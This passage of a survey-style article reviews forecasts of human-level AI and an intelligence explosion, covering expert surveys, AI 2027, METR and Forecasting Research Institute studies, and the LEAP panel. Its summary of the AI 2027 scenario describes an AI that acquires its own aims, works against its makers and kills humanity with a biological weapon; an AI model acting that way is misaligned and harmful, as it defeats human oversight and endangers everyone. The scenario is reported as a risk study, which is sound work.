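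Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), replied that the two sets of results were consistent. Russell, a leading AI researcher and one of the best-known people warning about the danger, had himself answered "more than 25 years". The poll had included no question about danger. Dafoe and Russell added that the same figures could have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an insult to Bostrom but maintained that his article had offered unique data.

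His poll did show that a quarter of the fellows thought superintelligence would never come, which a median date would hide. The fellows were also right that it would not come within ten years, the only one of their answers that can be checked so far. That period ended in March 2026 without an AI that fitted the definition.

### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who had found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts, wanted to avoid any accusation that the organisers had hand-picked the sample. She and her colleagues sent surveys to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, regardless of their views about the future. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025)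 reported the next two.

They also made the definition of HLMI stricter, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the later rounds, they told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what was feasible rather than what people would adopt. They asked separately about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

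| Survey | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those fourteen months, in November 2022. The organisers also expanded the survey from two conferences to five conferences and a journal, but this does not explain the shift. People who had published at the two original conferences made up 58% of the 2023 sample, and their opinions were very similar to everyone else's.

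*Forecasting AI Progress* (Baobao Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019. Respondents gave 2060 for machines that outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That should be easier than HLMI, so a date almost the same as in 2016 suggests that many respondents did not pay close attention to the definition. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey altered many of the questions, which limits the comparison. Zhang and her colleagues also asked 49 people who had answered in 2016 the original question again. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be due to chance.

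The average forecasts hide large disagreements. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74.

As of December 2026, machines still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people. The only HLMI forecast dates that have passed are 2022, from Müller and Bostrom's survey, and 2025, from the 2016 survey. Respondents gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by those dates, so its absence provides almost no evidence about their accuracy.

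### From three answers to one date

No one in these surveys wrote down a complete forecast. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half estimated its chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her colleagues turned these into a single date in three steps:

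1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing the probability that HLMI would have arrived by any given year. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% and rise towards 100%.
2. For every future year, they averaged the probabilities from all the curves.
3. They read off the year in which this average reached 50%.

The median answers in 2023 were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve fits these answers well, passing through about 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates. It fits some other answers badly, because two numbers determine the curve and it cannot always pass through three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) found one respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he replaced the gamma curves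 with more flexible ones that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

The averaging step matters more. The 2047 date is the year in which the mean probability of HLMI reaches 50%, though reports often describe it as the median researcher's forecast, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) does. If three people's curves give HLMI a 95%, a 45% and a 10% chance by 2047, the mean is 50%, but the middle person thinks HLMI will probably come later. The choice made little difference to the 2016 survey, where Zhang and her colleagues reanalysed the data using the median curve parameters and got 2058 instead of 2061.

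The curves also assume that HLMI will come eventually. Where a respondent wrote "never", the analysts entered 100 million years, according to an earlier preprint on the 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

### The intelligence-explosion questions

The surveys included separate questions about what would happen after HLMI. One presented an argument much like Good's, that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will accelerate technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this loop could within five years make technology advance "more than an order of magnitude faster", or over ten times faster, so a decade's progress at the old rate would take less than a year. Respondents chose one of five probability bands to show how likely they thought the argument was to be broadly correct.

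In two more questions, respondents estimated the chance of explosive technological progress and the chance of AI vastly better than people at everything, each within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. Between about 210 and 390 people answered each question in each survey, and the medians barely changed between surveys.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
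| Explosive progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

These answers are fairly consistent, with a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within two years, roughly even odds within five and an 80% chance within thirty. Grace and her colleagues concluded that the typical respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave it a substantial probability. That is true of a sudden explosion, but the typical respondent did expect one if it could take up to thirty years.

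Respondents also thought explosive progress was more likely than vastly superhuman AI. Many of them must have believed that machines at most somewhat better than people could set off the acceleration, as Hanson had argued in 2008. People might still be able to follow progress at ten times its old speed, so respondents who accepted the argument were not necessarily predicting the Singularity.

The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 while these answers stayed about the same, mainly because the questions assume that HLMI already exists. ChatGPT was evidence that machines were closer to matching people, but poor evidence about what would happen once they did, since no AI system of 2023 did nearly all the research in any field. To revise their answers, respondents would have needed to learn how much harder each improvement gets when machines do the work, which nobody had measured.

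The form of the answers also helped to keep the medians stable. Opinion can shift considerably within a band of 41% to 60%, and people who give a percentage tend to pick round numbers. Someone with no opinion is also likely to choose "about even". The stability over seven years more likely reflects a lack of new evidence than settled judgement. Respondents also disagreed with one another. In 2016 the middle half of the answers on explosive progress within two years ranged from 5% to 50%.

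Respondents' answers about the period after HLMI were stable, but they imply an earlier explosion because the expected date of HLMI moved forward. If there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060 and an 80% chance of explosive progress within 30 years after it, the chance of such progress by 2090 is at least 40%. With HLMI at 2047, that date becomes 2077. This calculation is rough and combines answers from different people, but it shows that expectations about the explosion had changed more than the table suggests.

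Most respondents said progress in their area of AI had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first (67% in 2016 and 60% in 2023). However, most had worked in their area for only five or six years, and faster progress does not show that AI caused the speedup.

### Tasks, jobs and the wording of the question

Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every task (HLMI) by 2047, but put full automation of labor 69 years later. The gap was more than sixty years in every round, though the two dates should be about the same because jobs consist of tasks. The 2016 answers were even less consistent about AI research, the job on which Good's feedback loop most depends. Respondents from every region gave dates at least 80 years away for machines that could replace an AI researcher, far later than the 45 years given for machines that could do everything.

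Grace and her colleagues do not know the cause. They suggested several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.
- The question on full automation came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and an invitation to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have made people more cautious.
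- Some people may have been thinking of physical work, or of when employers would actually use the machines.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities for set years gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. The organisers assigned the two versions at random, so the wording must have caused the difference. Adamczewski published the raw median answers, which show the inconsistency.

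| Event | Answer when asked for the year of a 50% chance | Answer when asked for the chance by a set year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | In 20 years | 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| Machines can do every job | In 70 years | 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

One likely reason is that people asked to name the year when the chance reaches 10% have to accept that it will, while those asked for the chance by a given year can answer zero. Half of those asked for the chance of full automation within ten years answered 0%. Zhang and her colleagues found the same effect in 2019. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and her colleagues average the two. The difference in wording doesn't explain the 2023 shift towards earlier dates, because even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

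Adamczewski went further and merged the questions about tasks and jobs. Using medians instead of means, he estimated a 50% chance by 2073, but he recommended giving a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. The 2073 figure is a compromise between two contradictory answers, so there is no particular reason to think it is right, but it does use all the evidence. Most people who cite the survey use only part of the evidence. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited it and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the full automation date, which was later.

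### Who answered, and whether they can forecast

About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not reply, which could in principle make the result meaningless. Respondents gave a mean probability of 50% for HLMI by 2047. If all the nonrespondents would have said 0%, the mean for everyone invited would be 7.5%, and if they would all have said 100%, it would be 92.5%.

Critics gave reasons to expect some bias. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the people who reply are more junior or keener to have their voices heard. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that several told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Both were mainly concerned with the survey's questions on human extinction,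 but their points also apply to its questions about an intelligence explosion.

Grace answered such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. She wrote that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size and that a comparable survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%. The organisers had paid respondents $50 each and sent several reminders. They had described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people with strong views. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

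The organisers also looked up the backgrounds of people who had not replied. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to answer as the average person invited, and they expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the date slightly earlier. On Mitchell's point about junior researchers, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted people's HLMI dates in 2016. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, so enthusiasts or alarmists are unlikely to have dominated the results, but most of the dates came from people who had given the question little thought.

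Grace had no such rebuttal to the charge that AI researchers are not skilled forecasters. The paper on the first survey cited a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation from past data. It gave two reasons to hope that AI researchers might do better: progress in many technologies has been regular, and averaging many guesses cancels out some of the errors. But averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, and the effects of wording show that such errors can be decades long. In the FAQ, Grace acknowledged that the answers are inconsistent and vary so widely that most individuals must be far from the truth. She defended the survey by arguing that governments have to act on somebody's guess about AI, and that the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

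That is a good reason to run the survey but a weak one for quoting 2047 as though it were a measurement. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that researchers in 2023 expected human-level machines much sooner than they had a year earlier, and were about evenly divided on whether explosive progress would quickly follow.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by January 2026, and the April 2026 review of AGI forecasting still relied on the 2023 survey.

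## Shorter timelines and divided experts, 2023 to mid-2026

Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a combined forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task. By 2025 the heads of several AI companies expected something close to that before 2030, and a group of safety researchers had published a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. In spring 2026 the median forecast from a large expert panel was still 2050.

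ChatGPT changed some prominent minds quickly. Geoffrey Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023, as he left Google, he revised this to 5 to 20 years, though "without much confidence".

### Dated claims by Kurzweil and company leaders

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024, Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He told the *Guardian* that for a few years after 2029, AI might still trail the best people at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

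Computing power per dollar had grown more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. According to his 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling about every 16 months, while the formula he fitted in 2001 implies a gain of about 220,000 times by 2023. He also told the *Guardian* that intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045, whereas his 2005 book had predicted a billionfold expansion. If doublings continue to take 16 months, computing power per dollar in 2045 will be tens of thousands of times below his old formula, so the original calculation would fail even with a threshold a thousand times lower. He could still be right about human-level AI by 2029, because developers have compensated for slower hardware progress by spending far more on hardware and improving their algorithms.

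The heads of AI companies mostly dated the arrival of very capable machines and left the Singularity undated.

| Forecaster | Statement | Event | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than any single person | End of 2025 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than all people combined | Perhaps 2027 or 2028, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
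| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI | Probably before January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035, possibly the early end |

Musk's first date has passed, but that forecast is hard to score because he called the event "increasingly likely" and gave no test for it. By the end of 2025, AI systems beat most people on many written exams, but none was better than the best person at everything. His forecast for 2030 is easier to score because he put the probability at "~100%". If it fails, his Brier score will be about 1, the worst possible.

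Amodei's predictions stop short of a Singularity. In an essay of October 2024, he wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He expected it to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. But he rejected the idea that it would transform the world in days, because experiments take time and much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Max More had made nearly the same objection to Vinge in 1998.

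Altman used the word "singularity" in the title of a June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", in which he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The timeline he gave was modest. He said that 2025 had already brought agents that do real cognitive work, and he forecast that systems that find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026 and that robots that can do tasks in the physical world might arrive in 2027. He called the help that AI already gave AI researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that this was not the same as AI rewriting its own code unaided.

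Altman pictured a smooth exponential curve on which each new marvel soon becomes routine. This is close to what Kurzweil meant by "singularity" and far from what Vinge meant, which was a point beyond which people cannot foresee the future. Altman went on to describe the 2030s, predicting that intelligence and energy would be abundant and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

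### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how an intelligence explosion might unfold month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the small group that produced it. Eli Lifland, a co-author with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that he and his colleagues had found no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

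They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster because in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had published a forecast that correctly included $100 million training runs, sweeping controls on chip exports and AI that reasons in written steps.

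The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain:

1. In mid-2025 AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable. Coding agents begin to save engineers hours or days.
2. In late 2025 OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research.
3. In early 2026 its new model makes research on algorithms about 50% faster.
4. In March 2027 AI becomes a superhuman coder, and research runs at 4 times the speed that people would manage alone.
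5. Later that year AI becomes a superhuman researcher, which raises the multiplier to 25. OpenBrain's AI now has aims of its own and works against its makers.
6. OpenBrain and the US government learn of the danger and must decide whether to slow down or race against China.

The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, robots build up an industrial base, and the AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, the government pools computing power and brings in outside experts, and people keep control, although a small committee ends up with most of the power.

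The argument depends on the multipliers, which measure how much AI speeds up research. Beside the text, the AI Futures Project displays milestones with a multiplier of 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence in general. At 250, one day's research equals about eight months of work by people alone, and at 2,000 it equals five and a half years. The scenario puts numbers on Good's loop, and in it the loop runs from superhuman coding to superintelligence within a year.

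The numbers were partly guesses. An outside critic read the code behind the group's timeline model and found several faults. The group conceded that a graph it had shared did not closely match the model's typical output, and dropped one of its arguments for faster-than-exponential progress.

### The most likely year and the median

The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (the mode), but many readers took it for the date by which the group thought AGI would probably exist. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that their medians had been somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out.

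The mode and the median differ because AI can arrive only a few years early but can arrive many decades late. Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 gives these probabilities:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 10% | 53% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 47% | 100% |

If no single year after 2029 gets more than 10%, the mode is 2027. The median is 2029, and this forecaster sees a 72% chance that AI will not arrive by the end of 2027. A scenario has to set its events in some year, and the most likely year is a natural choice, but readers could not infer that 72% chance from the "2027" on the cover.

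The confusion returned when the group revised its dates in December 2025. The *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared its old mode with new medians. That comparison shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. The newspapers had also mistaken results based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's view. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not presented its old medians or its new mode prominently.

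### Revisions in both directions

There had been a real but smaller delay. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Most of the change came from better modeling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less came from new evidence.

The new model has three stages. In the first, AI becomes an automated coder that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The estimated date for this stage is based mainly on tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before AI usually fails at it. In the second, AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing good experiments and learning from them, improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, the intelligence explosion, AI does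 all the research on AI.

Whether the third stage is explosive depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of ability can come sooner than the last. If not, progress may taper off until more computing power is available. The model thus includes Hanson's 1998 objection as a number, but nobody has measured that number well.

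Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. In the scenario, it takes less than a year.

In 2026 the dates came forward again. The table gives the median forecasts for an automated coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
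| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited faster progress on METR's tests. They had assumed that the length of task AI could handle doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. A new model also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to manage, from three years of a person's work to one. At one doubling every four months, this second change alone brings his forecast for an automated coder forward by about six months.

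By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had a second method, which they described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding. They assumed that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the level for an automated coder at 20, so the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

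The starting value is disputed. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees reported an uplift of about 4 in an internal survey. The date moves to spring 2029 if the starting value is 1.2, and to spring 2027 if it is 4 and the doubling time is 3.5 months, as the survey suggested.

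The group also checked events against the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the step the scenario puts in March 2027 would come in about March 2028. Like Kurzweil, the forecasters were assessing their own predictions, but they rated themselves much less favorably than he did.

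When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a nearly identical coding milestone was 2030. Over the next sixteen months he moved it two years later and then back to 2030. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but swings of this size suggest that the date was never known to within a couple of years. Lifland's own range was far wider. In August 2026 he gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

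A larger revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, an acceleration as large as the one they now inferred had a probability under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

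The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepted METR's findings but thought the group had concluded too much from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he pointed out that faster AI research is evidence that AI can automate AI research. It provides little evidence about whether an AI that excels at that work would soon excel at everything else, which may require data from fields where experiments are slow. People with long timelines mostly doubt the second claim, so METR's estimate gives them little reason to change their minds.

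### Interviews with 25 researchers

The people who build AI disagree about the same step. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven were researchers at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and non-profits. Under the paper's definition, an intelligence explosion eventually continues without people.

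Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, usually because it would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner. People can worry greatly about an event they consider unlikely, so this answer is not a forecast. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

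Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes excellent at coding, then runs parts of research projects, and finally completes whole projects alone. They differed over what might block it. Eleven mentioned a shortage of computing power and five a shortage of data. Fifteen distinguished running experiments from thinking of good ones, and many expected thinking of good ones to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was judging ideas, because AI can already produce as many as anyone wants.

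Laboratory staff mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics were more sceptical of explosive growth and more often saw obstacles that would need new concepts. Both groups offered explanations for the difference. One laboratory researcher said that colleagues had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others noted that believers tend to leave universities for the laboratories, and that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate.

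These reasons might explain why the two groups differ, but they don't show which is right. Laboratory staff see new systems first, which should help them judge the next year or two. Early access helps less in predicting what happens after AI takes over the research, because nobody had seen that in 2025.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the counts, which are not a poll of the field. Of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited, 14% agreed to take part. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal connections and recommendations. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the interviews for the charts. The paper's results are also inconsistent: according to its summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their best research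 systems to themselves, but in its chart only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this.

### The odds of a threefold acceleration

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies and runs forecasting exercises, collected probability estimates from eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The main question was whether AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

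The organisers measured progress in "effective compute". If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms also halve the computing power needed for a given result, effective compute has risen fourfold. The measure works well for models that do the same things, but it is harder to apply when the newer model has abilities the older one could not have reached with any amount of computing power, so the organisers left the comparison to a hypothetical panel of experts.

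The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. The organisers then asked how likely it would be if certain events had already happened.

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate and barely changed the experts'. METR concluded that such a result would settle most of the disagreement. Agreement among a panel of experts that AI could replace human researchers would not settle most of it. In that case, the experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

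The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the consequences. The pilot included four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would soon transform the physical world. Many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder that transformation, as Amodei did to a lesser degree.

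The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth highest, so one or two experts could have shifted it a long way. A threefold acceleration is also well below the tenfold one in the Grace surveys, and greater spending could produce it without AI doing the research. But both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and its "23%"

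In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month the institute puts new questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, and it plans to continue until 2028. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and policy specialists. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the superforecasters either ranked in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament in at least one year or did very well on a public forecasting site.

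From the start the panel expected much less change than the company leaders did. In August 2025 Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by then.

The first results showed no clear difference between the four kinds of expert. About 5% of the comparisons between them would be statistically significant by chance alone, and 7.8% were. This seems to contradict the divide that Field and his colleagues found, but only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for the leading AI companies, so their views would barely affect the overall industry figures.

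The institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, finds cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported early on that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, and the result caused a dispute.

The experts had answered a different question, as the blogger Yarrow Bouchard found by looking up the survey's wording. It asked what percentage of panel members would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched events. Bouchard (2025) argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, someone may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and still be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

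Two imaginary experts show how much this matters. Both think that if progress is rapid, 90% of the panel will say so.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Votes for "rapid" if progress is not rapid | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 25% | 0% | 0.25 × 90% = 22.5% |
| Second expert | 10% | 15% | 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5% |

Both would answer 23%, even though one thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the other does. Nobody can work out the probability from the published figure.

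Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. The question asks about votes because the institute wants to score the forecasts, and people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. In early December 2025 the institute changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but the data are still flawed, because at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had answered as if the question asked for a probability.

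Bouchard also objected that the name of the "slow" scenario could lead people to expect more progress. In that scenario, AI does about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs and household robots load dishwashers. Murphy answered that respondents could pick it even if they expected less, and that some panel members thought AI had already reached that level. Murphy's two points show how little people agreed even about the AI of 2025.

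### AGI by 2050 and the rise of humans

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The question counts AGI as having arrived when most panel members agree that a commercial system outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

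Quoting 2050 alone overstates the panel's confidence. Multiplying the conditional chance for that year by 80% gives an overall chance of about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, so it falls in about 2057. The same calculation gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. These figures are rough, but they put the panel's even-odds date almost thirty years after Altman's.

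The panel also forecast how much AI would matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, for changes on the scale of the rise of humans, is the nearest thing in the survey to a Singularity. On average, experts assigned a probability of 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters assigned 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

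An 11% chance within 14 years is high for an event with one precedent in the history of our species. The figure measures belief in the Singularity only roughly, because AI could transform life that much at a pace people could follow. It is also an average, so a minority with high estimates can pull it up.

The institute repeated the question from the summer of 2025, so it could compare the same people's answers nine months apart. The last row of the table is about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. It comes from the next wave, in May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes.

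| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected level of impact by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Same question, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Expect AI to benefit the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did and nearly caught up with them, while the public's forecasts hardly changed. In the panel's first waves, superforecasters had expected slightly less progress than experts wherever the two groups differed, but their median date for AGI was now 2047, three years before the experts'. The panel's short-term forecasts of test results had often been too low, which may have been one reason for the revisions.

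Superforecasters were also the most likely to expect both benefits and a major accident. These expectations are consistent, because a more important technology can do more good and more harm. The public expected less of both, so experts and the public disagree more about how powerful AI will become than about whether it is good or bad.

In later waves, the panel forecast the effects of rapid progress, defined as AI that can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. In the tenth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panel members associated rapid progress with a ten-year rise in life expectancy.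 The 10% risk and the ten-year rise both assume rapid progress and don't indicate how likely it is. Even on that assumption, the panel forecast a far smaller gain in lifespan than Kurzweil, who hopes that some people now alive will live indefinitely.

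## How forecasts of AI abilities compared with results by December 2026

The panel's dates for AGI are still decades away, but some forecasts of narrower abilities can now be checked. In 2026 AI did far more in mathematics than almost anyone had expected. Robotics progressed more slowly than AI researchers had forecast ten years earlier.

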